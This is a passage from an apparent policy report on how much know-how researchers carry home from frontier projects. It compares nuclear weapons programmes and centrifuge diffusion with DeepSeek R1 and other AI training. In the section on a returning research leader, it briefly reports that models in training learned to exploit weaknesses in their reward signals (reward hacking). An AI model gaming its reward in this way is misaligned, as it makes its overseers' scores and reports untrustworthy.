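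Those four years were slightly longer than the original project had taken. Khariton said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that Soviet scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments themselves. He had a motive for saying so, because by the early 1990s Russian physicists and former intelligence officers were arguing in public over who deserved the credit. But other evidence supports him. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the first design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. The scientists had little experience of mass production, so in 1948 the government appointed a senior mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy to run the engineering. The documents did save effort in one respect, because together with an official American report published in 1945, they gave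 the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

Besides Fuchs's papers, the Soviet programme benefited from Khariton's training abroad. He took his doctorate at Cambridge in the 1920s, in the laboratory where Chadwick worked. This fits Carrigan's pattern only loosely, since Khariton left a decade before anyone discovered nuclear fission. But at Cambridge he learned to do experimental physics well, which was part of what enabled his team to use Fuchs's papers.

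### Why test dates do not measure the value of people

The table below lists the five best-documented nuclear weapons programmes in MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology, with the number of years worked out from their dates.

| Programme | Began | First test | Years | Significant contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
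| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No evidence of it |

Britain is the only country in the table that had people from an earlier design team, yet it took longer than the Soviet Union and as long as France. The countries differed in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that Penney's experience was useless or harmful.

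The Soviet programme had Stalin's personal backing and could draw on the whole country. In Britain, factories were stopping work for lack of coal early in 1947, and organisations with other priorities resisted giving up skilled staff. The weapons team had to fight the rest of the armaments establishment over 30 key people, of whom it kept 25. Between January 1946 and March 1953 Britain spent £44 million on building nuclear weapons facilities. At the wartime rate of four dollars to the pound, that is about $176 million, compared with nearly $2 billion for the American project. The two totals cover slightly different things, but that does not explain such a large gap.

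Neither Britain nor the Soviet Union could test a bomb until it had enough plutonium. Windscale cast its first piece of plutonium metal on 31 March 1952, but it was not pure enough to use. Penney received his first shipment in June and tested the bomb in October, so a more experienced weapons team could hardly have tested much sooner. The Soviet test also came within months of the first sufficient supply. In both cases the date mostly reflects how quickly the country built reactors and chemical plants, and most of Penney's colleagues from Los Alamos had little experience of either. But if the plutonium had come earlier, the weapons work might have delayed the British test. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe the last year as a race in which the British solved serious problems at the last moment.

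The comparison also does not fully separate people from documents, because both countries depended on Fuchs. The Soviet Union used his papers, and Britain used his memory and the papers he had kept. Britain also did not end up building an exact copy. Penney changed the design in 1950, mainly for safety in the aircraft, and again in 1951, which added work that the Soviet team avoided. The starting date is open to argument too. The table counts Britain's time from 1947, but ministers had approved a plutonium reactor in December 1945, almost seven years before the test.

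With only two countries and at least this many differences between them, no calculation can isolate what the people contributed. That would require knowing how long Britain would have taken without the mission. The nearest substitute is a comparison within the British programme. Its scientists had a clear idea of what to make when they began subjects they had worked on in America, and very little idea when they began the others. This suggests that returning staff saved time, but probably months on particular problems rather than years on the whole programme. However, part of the difference may be that plutonium metallurgy, which they had not worked on in America, was harder.

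For a joint AI project, the counterpart of plutonium is computing power. Secondees who had learned to train very large models would go home to a programme that might not be able to train one, and they could not fully use what they knew until it could, just as Penney had to wait for plutonium. The comparison is not exact, because an AI researcher can use much of what she knows on smaller models, whereas Penney's team could not make a bomb with less than the necessary plutonium. But anyone who compares two countries' progress in AI to find out what returning researchers contributed will face the same difficulty, and should first check which country had the chips.

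### French chemists and Chinese physicists

Several French scientists also spent part of the war at the Montreal Laboratory, and the Allied governments quarrelled over what they might take home. Lew Kowarski led the construction of the first reactor outside the United States, which started up in Canada in September 1945. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist, worked for some months in 1942 with the Chicago group that was learning to separate plutonium, and then continued this work in Montreal. Both returned to France in 1946 and took leading posts in its new Atomic Energy Commission. France started its first reactor in December 1948, and Goldschmidt's chemists obtained the country's first plutonium, a tiny amount, in 1949.

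France had a working reactor less than three years after the scientists returned, which was quick for a country recovering from occupation. They had done this kind of work before, but none of them had designed a weapon. France had no weapons programme until much later, because political opposition was significant and many people thought only a superpower could manage it. The British test in 1952 weakened that belief. Newspapers reported that a medium-sized European country had succeeded, and this encouraged France more than anything its scientists had brought back.

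The French government committed to a bomb in 1954 and set up two research centres the following year. In 1957 the project employed more than 750 people, not counting those who produced plutonium, and that number tripled in two years. France tested its first device in February 1960. Its designers had to solve most of the practical problems themselves, so the French case supports Carrigan on reactors and plutonium, and Dennis on the weapon. The fourteen years between the scientists' return and the test provide almost no evidence about tacit knowledge, because for most of that time the government had not committed to building a bomb.

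China took part in a fully joint laboratory, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, which was set up in 1956 as a centre for socialist countries and did open research in physics. Wang Ganchang worked there from 1956 to 1960 and became a vice-director, and his group discovered a new particle. Zhou Guangzhao, a younger theorist, spent about four years there. Both joined the Chinese weapons programme soon after they went home, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, less than four years after Wang returned.

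MacKenzie and Spinardi found that nobody in the Chinese project appears to have had direct experience of designing weapons in the Soviet Union or the West. The joint institute at Dubna did not teach weapons design. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb in 1957 but did not deliver one. The weapons designers were the least helpful of the Soviet advisers in China, and their Chinese colleagues remembered them as "mute monks" who would read but not speak. When Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960, the designers left behind shredded papers, from which the Chinese recovered some useful data.

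Chinese histories often retell an episode that shows what Zhou brought home. The theorists had repeated a long calculation many times and kept getting an answer that disagreed with a Soviet adviser's figure. Zhou used a general physical argument to show that the adviser's figure could not be right, and the team went on with its own. He knew no secrets that his colleagues did not, but he had spent four years doing difficult theoretical work among very good physicists, and he trusted his own reasoning enough to reject an authority. A joint AI project that kept foreign researchers away from its most sensitive work might still send them home with that sort of confidence.

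It is hard to say how much this affected the date. The Soviet Union had also given China a reactor and designs for a uranium plant, and had trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers. Several hundred thousand people worked on the programme, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to look for uranium. Most of the obstacles were practical, as in the other countries. The training fits Carrigan's pattern well, but the Chinese designers had to work out the weapon largely for themselves, as Dennis would expect.

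### Two men and the centrifuge

Individuals played a clearer part in the spread of the gas centrifuge than in the spread of the bomb. Soviet forces captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, at the end of the war, and he worked on centrifuges in captivity with a group of German and Austrian specialists. The Soviet authorities released him in 1956 but kept his notes. He was surprised to find that Western engineers were years behind his group.

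In 1958 Zippe went to the University of Virginia, which had an American government contract for centrifuge research. He rebuilt the machine largely from memory in about two years and described it in a 1960 report. This is the strongest evidence among the cases here that a person can carry a technique abroad without documents, although Zippe took it to a third country that had not seconded him, rather than home. The task was much smaller than building a bomb. One skilled person could understand most of a single machine, as the Glasgow physicist did with the sapphire measurement. Virginia also had an experienced centrifuge group under Jesse Beams, so Zippe's colleagues could follow what he was doing.

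Carrigan notes that the specifications in Zippe's report helped Iraqi scientists with their own centrifuges decades later. Zippe had made part of what he knew explicit, so a country he had never worked for could use it. Even so, Iraq had no enrichment plant on the necessary scale by 1991. War and a change of method caused some of that delay, so it is only weak evidence that the report was less useful than Zippe himself would have been.

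Zippe moved on to West Germany, and German work based on his designs contributed to Urenco, the enrichment consortium that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded in the early 1970s. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a doctorate from Belgium, came across this work through Urenco. In May 1972 he joined a Dutch engineering firm that supplied Urenco's Dutch partner. He translated technical documents and visited the enrichment plant at Almelo. In 1974 he offered to help Pakistan's prime minister, and in December 1975 he went home.

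Khan was at the firm for about three and a half years, roughly as long as the longest stay of any member of the British Mission. He brought back drawings and the names of companies that made the parts, as well as what he had learned by working there. In 1976 he took over a laboratory of his own, and by his account it first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after his return. Pakistan already had an enrichment project and engineers, and it could buy much of the equipment in Europe from suppliers that Khan knew about. Because this case combined explicit knowledge, purchases and tacit knowledge, it does not show how much the tacit knowledge contributed. Dennis says only that Pakistan appears to have acquired its knowledge of enrichment through Khan, if news reports can be trusted.

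Pakistan made slower progress on the bomb itself than on enrichment. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb that it had already tested, and Dennis cites reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Pakistan still needed several years to master the design, and Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed up its work. The enrichment programme had someone who had worked beside the machines, while the bomb programme had documents but, as far as anyone has shown, no comparable person. This suggests that experienced people transfer more know-how than documents do, although the two tasks were so different that the comparison is weak evidence at best.

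### Where each reading holds

Carrigan and Dennis partly describe different kinds of knowledge. Most of the training Carrigan describes was general, in reactors, nuclear physics or running a laboratory, while Dennis writes about the particular skills needed to build one kind of weapon. A country can gain a great deal of general knowledge and still have to develop the weapon-building skills itself, as France and China did. In South Africa, too, the foreign training preceded the weapons programme but did not replace it.

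Britain is harder to classify. Its returning scientists led the programme, wrote the manual and argued for plutonium, as Carrigan's reading predicts. Britain had to develop the production skills again, as Dennis says, but his phrase suggests that the experience at Los Alamos hardly counted. Penney's team already knew the principles and which parts a bomb needs. When Britain and the United States resumed cooperation in 1958, they found that their weapons technology had developed in what Fakley calls "remarkably similar" ways over eleven years apart. Some of that similarity may come from their common starting point at Los Alamos, and some from the physics, which limits the number of good designs.

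The Soviet Union succeeded quickly with no returning weapons scientists, which makes it the strongest evidence for Dennis and against Carrigan. It also shows how far money and priority can make up for the absence of such scientists. Zippe and Khan are the best examples of how much one person can contribute, in a technique small enough for that person to know most of it, though Zippe does not fit Carrigan's account of states training and recalling their own citizens. MacKenzie and Spinardi fall between Dennis and Carrigan. They accept that a country can build a bomb without contact with people who have done it, and they note that even Britain, which had such people, faced significant new work.

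They also found that tacit knowledge may matter less in later steps. Four countries followed the United States in moving from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, and three of them did so faster than the Americans had. By then each had its own experienced designers and knew that a hydrogen bomb could be built. Something similar might apply to AI. Returning staff could save a programme that had never trained a large model from many early mistakes, while a programme that had trained several would need them less for the next one.

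Britain's delay in using what its scientists had learned also helped the United States keep its lead, which matters to any member worried about relative gains. The scientists had their knowledge by 1945, but Britain did not test an atomic bomb until October 1952, which put it roughly where the United States had been seven years earlier. The United States tested its first hydrogen device less than a month later, on 1 November, and Britain did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1957. Britain had spent most of the seven years before its first test on plants, materials and manufacture. An AI programme with enough computing power has much less to build before it can try out what its returning staff have learned, so a leading member of a joint project could not count on a delay that long.

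## What a researcher can carry out of a frontier AI laboratory

Gernot Zippe rebuilt a centrifuge largely from memory, whereas Penney's colleagues could describe a bomb but did not know how to make every part of it. A frontier AI model is more like the bomb, because it needs many inputs and no single person knows them all. The table below lists eight of these inputs and assumes an honest secondee who takes no files.

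| Input | Can one person remember it? | Does it need files? | Does it work at home without the other inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | No | No, it needs the chips themselves | No, chips need code and data |
| Data | Only how colleagues chose and cleaned it | Yes | Partly, because the home programme can collect its own |
| Code | The design, but not the code itself | Yes | Partly, if the home programme has similar chips |
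| Trained weights | No | Yes | Yes, given enough chips to run the model |
| Methods that fit into a few sentences | Yes | No | No, they need a good model to start from and computing power |
| Knowledge of what failed | Mostly | Records of the exact conditions help | Only if the home programme would have tried the same things |
| Judgement in large training runs | Yes, as a skill | No, though monitoring tools help | Only if the home programme trains large models |
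| Organisation of teams | Only the part she saw | Written procedures help a little | No, it needs colleagues in the other specialities |

### Chips and files

Secondees leave the project's chips behind, but the value of their skills depends partly on those chips, because engineers learn to get the most out of particular equipment. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, one effect of the shortage of advanced chips is that Chinese laboratories spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese-made chips. A secondee who had worked for two years on the joint project's chips and went home to a programme with different ones would have to relearn some of her job.

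DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has published one of the most detailed public accounts of how a leading model was made. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) explains how the company trained it on top of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A researcher who could never memorize that much data can still remember how her colleagues made a dataset. For R1, DeepSeek needed programming problems with tests that would catch wrong solutions, but the competition websites it took the problems from don't publish their tests, so it had one of its models write programs that generated candidate tests. It threw out the tests that correct solutions failed, then kept those that exposed known wrong solutions. It collected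 7,655 problems for this, and a colleague at home could repeat the procedure after hearing it once.

Code is similar. A good engineer remembers how she divided up a training system and why, and could write another, though it would take time. Public manuals have shortened that time. The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran over 4,000 experiments on up to 512 chips and condensed the results into a free guide of nearly 100 pages. A secondee who brings home the same knowledge saves her colleagues little more than the time it takes to read the guide.

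Weights are the most useful thing to take on their own, because anyone with enough chips can run them, but nobody can memorise the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3. A model's answers can also pass on some of its ability. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, and the smaller model scored 72.6% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. When DeepSeek instead put the same model directly through the kind of training used for R1, it scored 47.0%. At the average length Guo and colleagues give, the examples total about 4.3 billion tokens, which would fit on a memory stick. A joint project that guarded its weights but let staff copy large numbers of answers would have a gap in its security.

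### Methods, failures and judgement

Some methods are short enough to explain in a conversation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that many of the industry's algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. He was asking for protection from spies, so he had reason to choose a high figure.

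R1's method is an example, although it is no longer secret. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and adjusts. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a program gives each one a point if the final result is correct and nothing if it is wrong. (DeepSeek also gave points for the right format, which this example leaves out.) The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the group:

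advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. A correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6, so training makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. A secondee could teach this to a good colleague in ten minutes.

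What she says next about what goes wrong may be as useful as the method. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used a technique, Muon, that doubled what its model learned from each token, but training was unstable at large scale. The company needed a further technique, QK-Clip, before it could train a model with a trillion parameters. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, described this at a summit in Beijing in January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Researchers in a home programme who knew only about Muon would have run into the same instability.

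Published accounts leave out much of this. According to the introduction to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), research reports show only what worked and omit the late-night debugging and the bugs that are hard to spot. Tunstall writes in the abstract of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Both texts introduce more candid accounts, so their writers had some interest in making other reports look bad. Laboratories also publish some failures. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, for example, reports that adding more long documents to the training data did not improve the model's handling of long texts. Most of what a secondee knows about failures is probably untold knowledge, which she can pass on quickly.

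Judgement takes longer to pass on. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the OpenAI model of that name, quotes staff who discussed its training in public. They trained across several clusters because no single one had enough chips. The run was so slow at first that they expected it to take something like two years, but they sped it up by fixing problems as it went. Worrying signs turned out to be harmless about half the time. One fault was easy to dismiss because it caused a crash only once in every hundred or thousand steps, but the team kept looking until it found the cause. None of this would surprise an outsider, since Meta published a logbook in 2022 describing similar work on a large training run, but someone who has been through several such runs should still be better at telling harmless signs from serious ones.

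A returning researcher can use that skill only where somebody trains models of that size, and even there she would lack some of the tools. OpenAI had built systems to help its staff tell a hardware fault from a bug in the code, and she would have to ask her new colleagues to build similar ones.

Team organisation is the hardest input for one person to take home. Guo and colleagues list what each of R1's 18 core contributors did. Two showed that rewarding correct answers was enough to produce long reasoning, a third proposed the algorithm, and six built the software that ran it. Other groups prepared the mathematics and programming tasks. Any of the 18 could probably have explained the central idea, but few could have rebuilt the whole system alone.

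People in different specialities also have to understand one another. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models at the time of the Beijing summit, recalled that in 2021 the company's chip designers asked him whether AI models would still have the same basic architecture in three years. Neither side could follow the other's explanations, and he regrets missing the chance to design chips and models together. A secondee could tell her colleagues that such conversations are useful, but they would still have to learn how to make themselves understood.

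### A research leader comes home

Suppose the joint project had discovered R1's method and kept it secret. A research leader who worked on it returns to a national laboratory that has a competent team and a good base model (one trained only on general text) but has never trained a model to reason. The table uses DeepSeek's record as a guide to what she might remember, and shows what her colleagues could leave out.

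| Experiment | With her advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether rewarding only correct final answers produces long reasoning | Skip | She has seen it work |
| Score each step of the reasoning | Skip at first | It failed in the joint project |
| Search systematically through possible answers | Skip at first | It failed in the joint project |
| Try many settings of the algorithm | Shorten | She remembers a few values, but the best ones vary between models |
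| Test whether the home base model is strong enough | Run | She knows only the joint project's model |
| Test whether the automatic checks catch wrong answers | Run | The home programme must write its own questions and checks |
| Try out the training software on a smaller model | Run | The software and perhaps the chips are new |
| Train at full size | Run | The result is a file that she could not bring |

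A sensible team would try both of the approaches she rules out. The first uses a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning, which other researchers had already used with some success. DeepSeek gave up on it because it is hard to define a step, and harder to judge whether one is correct. The model being trained also learned to earn points by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring (reward hacking), and retraining the scoring model to prevent this took more computing power. The second approach, tree search, had worked for the Go program AlphaGo. But a written answer can continue in far more ways than a game of Go, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search.

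She can also save her colleagues from drawing the wrong conclusion from a bad setting. In DeepSeek's tests, a widely used older algorithm did much worse than DeepSeek's own when one setting had its usual value of 0.95, but almost as well at 1.0. A team that tried only the usual value might have given up on a usable algorithm. She can also tell them when to apply rewards based on people's preferences. DeepSeek added these only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of a late training stage, because the model began to exploit them when they were used for longer.

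Her colleagues still have to find out whether their own base model is strong enough. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model scored 77.9% on the AIME with this method, compared with 47.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The home laboratory might follow her advice exactly and still end up with a much weaker model than the one she worked on. Her colleagues also need thousands of questions with answers that a program can check, and software that can generate, score and learn from long answers without wasting the chips. DeepSeek tested its approach on a 30-billion-parameter model before scaling up, and the home programme would do something similar, mainly to find bugs.

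DeepSeek's full-size run took 512 chips about 198 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost about $202,000, and all the stages of R1's training together cost about $294,000. The Decoder puts the training of DeepSeek's model at about $5 million, which fits the base model and not R1. None of these figures includes salaries or the failed experiments. The research leader hardly reduces the cost of the final run, but she saves the work that came before it, which DeepSeek has not put a price on.

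A seconded researcher's memory of what failed could also mislead her colleagues at home. DeepSeek's first attempts, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one, consistently failed to improve the models' AIME scores. She might tell her colleagues not to bother with small models. But Guo and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3% on the AIME with the same kind of training, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. They warn that their failures do not prove that an approach cannot work. Before ruling anything out, a home programme should ask her what size of model she tried and how long her team persisted.

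### How far an announcement replaced staff

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but it did not publish the method. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the December version of o1. It was slightly behind in programming contests, with a rating of 2029 against 2061, and further behind on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% against 75.7%. As far as is publicly known, nobody from the team that built o1 worked on R1.

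DeepSeek already had most of the other inputs, which helps explain why knowing that the result was possible seemed to replace the movement of staff almost completely. It had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm earlier in 2024, and it had a very strong base model and people who could run large training jobs. It was also only a little way behind the leader, so it had the absorptive capacity to use a hint.

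DeepSeek may also have started before the announcement. Guo and colleagues describe the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter mathematical model, released in August 2024, as evidence that a model can learn to reason without having seen o1's reasoning. Their wording doesn't make clear whether they ran the experiment before OpenAI released o1 or afterward, using the older model. If they ran it before, DeepSeek found the central idea independently, and the announcement only led it to spend more on the idea.

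Some knowledge also passed through training data. The web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have helped DeepSeek-V3 indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not collect them on purpose. The data ends in July 2024, so these answers came from models older than o1 and could not have shown DeepSeek-V3 how o1 reasoned.

A secondee from OpenAI might still have helped DeepSeek by telling it not to spend time on process reward models and tree search, if OpenAI had already tried them. Later teams could learn about DeepSeek's failures from its publications. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) contains a graph of R1's development, based entirely on what DeepSeek published, that includes the two abandoned approaches and the reasons for abandoning them. A secondee would also have known that OpenAI's method worked before the public did, since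 OpenAI must have known for some time before announcing it. The fact that a method works would be among the most valuable things a researcher could report from a joint project that kept such results secret, but if the project announced them, rivals would learn that much without sending anybody.

Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before joining the Chinese company Tencent, said something similar about pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. At the Beijing summit he said that once someone has shown that something is possible, Chinese teams are confident of working it out within months. He thought they found it much harder to explore unproven ideas, such as how a model might keep learning after training. But an announcement does little to shorten the time a laboratory needs to build shared understanding. Yao said that this understanding takes time to develop, and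 that OpenAI had started a year before its Chinese competitors.

R1 may be an unusually favourable case for a follower. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that a new technique often comes with unused computing power, data and efficiency improvements. Progress at that stage is quick, so a follower who joins early can catch up quickly. Following a method that the leader had spent years refining would probably be slower.

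A year after DeepSeek's success, Chinese models still trailed the best American ones. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that speakers at the Beijing summit warned about the gap, and that Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, thought it might still be widening. Lin said that American companies might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and that his own team used most of what it had to serve existing customers. Neither an announcement nor a returning researcher would have solved that shortage.

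### What AI agents change

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now write much of the code at the leading laboratories and lead some of the research. Well before that, OpenAI said in a Latent Space interview with its staff, *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, that its coding agent had worked for up to seven hours on complicated reorganisations of code. Nobody appears to have measured how this affects the knowledge that people take with them when they leave, so the arguments on either side rest mostly on reasoning.

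Know-how may move from people into the laboratory's models and tools. An agent that had read the records of every past training run might become better than most staff at recognising a harmless alarm, but a secondee who learned to consult it would not have it at home. The weapons designers' judgement suffered when testing stopped, and researchers who leave debugging to agents could similarly lose the skill or never acquire it. Because agents work by writing code and text, they also leave more of a laboratory's know-how in files, and the joint project can restrict access to those.

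DeepSeek's work already involved some of this. Its staff edited some of R1's reasoning by hand to make it easier to read, then used an existing model to rewrite many more examples in the same style, and checked the results. They also used another model to help produce the programming tests. A researcher who had done this work would have taken home good instructions for a model, but would have needed a model able to follow them.

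The same example supports the opposite view, because the home programme could use a different model. Much of an agent's ability is general programming skill, which companies sell to anyone or give away in open models. Agents may therefore supply some of the specialities that a home programme lacks, at least well enough to start. They could write the training software that six people built for R1 and run the smaller tests. A secondee who knows which short method works, and which variants to avoid, would then need far fewer skilled colleagues to turn it into a working system, so her knowledge would become more valuable.

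Agents still need chips for their experiments, and somebody has to notice when a result is wrong. A model trained only on public sources can also provide little information about the failures that laboratories leave out of their papers, so it is least able to replace the part of a secondee's knowledge that is hardest to get elsewhere. Access to models is also uneven. Yao pointed out that people in China might not be able to use Anthropic's Claude and would have to rely on Chinese models, and DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to use from mainland China.

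The two views are partly about different kinds of knowledge. Skill at routine engineering will probably be less useful to a home programme, whether or not staff still learn it, because agents can do more of that work anywhere. Knowing what to attempt and what to leave alone should become more useful. It is harder to predict what will happen to judgement in the largest runs, because that depends on whether staff or agents make the decisions, and laboratories disclose little about this.

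A government could lose much of the benefit of a secondment if its researcher came home to far weaker agents than she had worked with. When it negotiates membership, it may therefore care as much about whether its home programme can use the joint project's models as about how many people it can send.

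## What the careers of AI researchers show

Many AI researchers have worked abroad and then gone home or stayed, and many more have moved between companies. Their careers give some idea of how many people return and how much the organisations that hire them gain. But few of them were secondees, so their careers are only an indirect guide to a joint project.

### How many researchers went home

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up 100 researchers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. All 100 had taken a first degree in China and were doing research at American institutions in 2019. They came from a sample of 675 people who had papers accepted that year by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that takes about a fifth of submissions. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, had already recorded where the people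 in the sample worked and where they took their first degrees, as a rough guide to where they came from. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

This result is close to the historical pattern, in which about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term. Sheehan and Zhuang thought the result might surprise people, because visa problems and political suspicion had given Chinese researchers reasons to leave. The sample is so small that, even if it were perfectly random, the true share moving to China could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

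Younger researchers may behave differently. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas estimated that 30% of the AI researchers around them go home, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. That is one student's impression, but Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that five or ten years ago a researcher who wanted to do the best AI work had to go to the United States, and that China now offers plenty of such work. Some Chinese researchers never leave. When the Paulson Institute repeated its study with authors from NeurIPS 2022, the share working at Chinese institutions had risen from 11% to 28%.

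Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at some of the country's best universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, whose account of unstable training at Moonshot AI appears above. He took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was lead author of widely cited papers. He founded Moonshot in 2023, and it has since raised more than a billion dollars. Some American start-ups now build their products on its Kimi models.

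One returning researcher can therefore matter a great deal, but Yang's success does not show how much he brought from Pittsburgh. He published his best-known work while he was there, so any Chinese team could read it. His training as a researcher was harder to copy, but he also had a lot of money and a team that solved its own problems.

At the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, Zegart and Johnston (2025) worked in the opposite direction. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* starts with the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and traces where they had been before. In June 2026 the institution published an update by Zegart and Johnston that added DeepSeek's two latest papers.

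| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors named on them | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five years or more in the United States | 9 | 13 |

Most of the Americans' contact with these researchers was brief. Of the 49 people in the first study who had an American affiliation, 31 had it for only one year.

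Some of the affiliations are probably mistakes. Zegart and Johnston took them from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers that can confuse people who share a name. Their list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. OpenAlex has probably credited some of DeepSeek's engineers with papers by American doctors and chemists. Such errors would make an engineer appear both to have worked in the United States and to have many citations, which could partly explain why the authors with American experience look like the most accomplished in the study. OpenAlex also misses people who worked in the United States without publishing, such as many company engineers, so the true number with American experience could be higher or lower than 49.

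Zegart and Johnston describe American institutions as stepping stones for people who then take their skills back to China. Sheehan and Zhuang found that most people stay. Both can be right, because they counted different groups. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States, 900 stay and 100 go home, and 30 of those who go home join one company. A study of that company would include the 30 who returned and none of the 900 who stayed. Nearly everyone in the update's sample had joined a Chinese company, so its finding that the length of people's stay did not predict whether they went home means little for researchers in general.

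The Hoover figures are more useful for judging whether DeepSeek depended on people with foreign experience. In the first study, 31 people, the core of the team, had worked on all five papers. Zegart and Johnston found affiliations for 28 of them. Half of those had worked or studied outside China, only slightly more than the 45% of all the authors. A few people could still have brought home something important, but a company with a mostly domestic staff built models very close to the best American ones.

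### Why secondees are more likely to go home

The Carnegie figure of 87 out of 100 is a poor guide to how many secondees would stay abroad. The researchers in that sample took their first degrees in China and later made careers in America. They decided for themselves whether to stay, and most of them probably had no employer in China keeping a post open. A government can choose secondees who have families and careers at home, continue to pay them and make them sign an agreement to return. The members of the British Mission to Los Alamos are a better guide, and most of them went home.

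The Carnegie figures show how attractive the host country can be. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for American companies and 40 were professors. More than half of the 41 worked for one of the seven largest technology companies. Secondees at a joint laboratory near companies like these would receive job offers. Some might go home only for as long as their agreement required and then leave for good. To know what it had gained, a government would have to count the people still working in its programme five years later, not just those who came back on the agreed date.

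The achievements of the ten who went to China are also a poor guide to what secondees would achieve. Someone who gives up a career in the United States has usually found something better to do, such as starting a company or running a department. A secondee returns because her secondment has ended, and may go back to her old job. Her ministry may also have chosen her because she was reliable or easy to spare. But a government that took the project seriously could send its best people and give them teams to lead when they came back, which most returning emigrants can't count on.

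The host also gains from the people it trains. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that researchers from China do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and that it was very hard to imagine anything taken from the United States matching that contribution. His argument is strong for emigrants, most of whom stay and contribute for decades, but weaker for secondees, who contribute for only two or three years before taking their experience to a programme that may be a competitor.

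### Does capability follow people?

Economists and management researchers have studied people who change employers for much longer than anyone has studied AI laboratories. Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut (1999) looked at patents for important semiconductor inventions and the later patents that cited them. They found that knowledge tended to stay local in some regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and that engineers moving between firms influenced how it spread there.

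Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. They wanted to know when a firm builds on knowledge from a new hire's previous employer, which they called learning by hiring. Such learning was more likely when the firm relied less on its own earlier inventions, when the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's main line of business. Engineers who moved between countries passed on knowledge about as well as those who moved within one.

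This seems to contradict Cohen and Levinthal, who held that organisations learn best about subjects close to what they already know. But the firms in the study were all competent enough to hire such an engineer and patent what followed. Within that group, firms may have listened more to newcomers in areas where they had no settled way of working. A firm may also already know a rival's patents in its main field, so a new engineer adds few citations there. A home programme might therefore learn more from a secondee by letting her start something new than by putting her in an established team that did not want advice.

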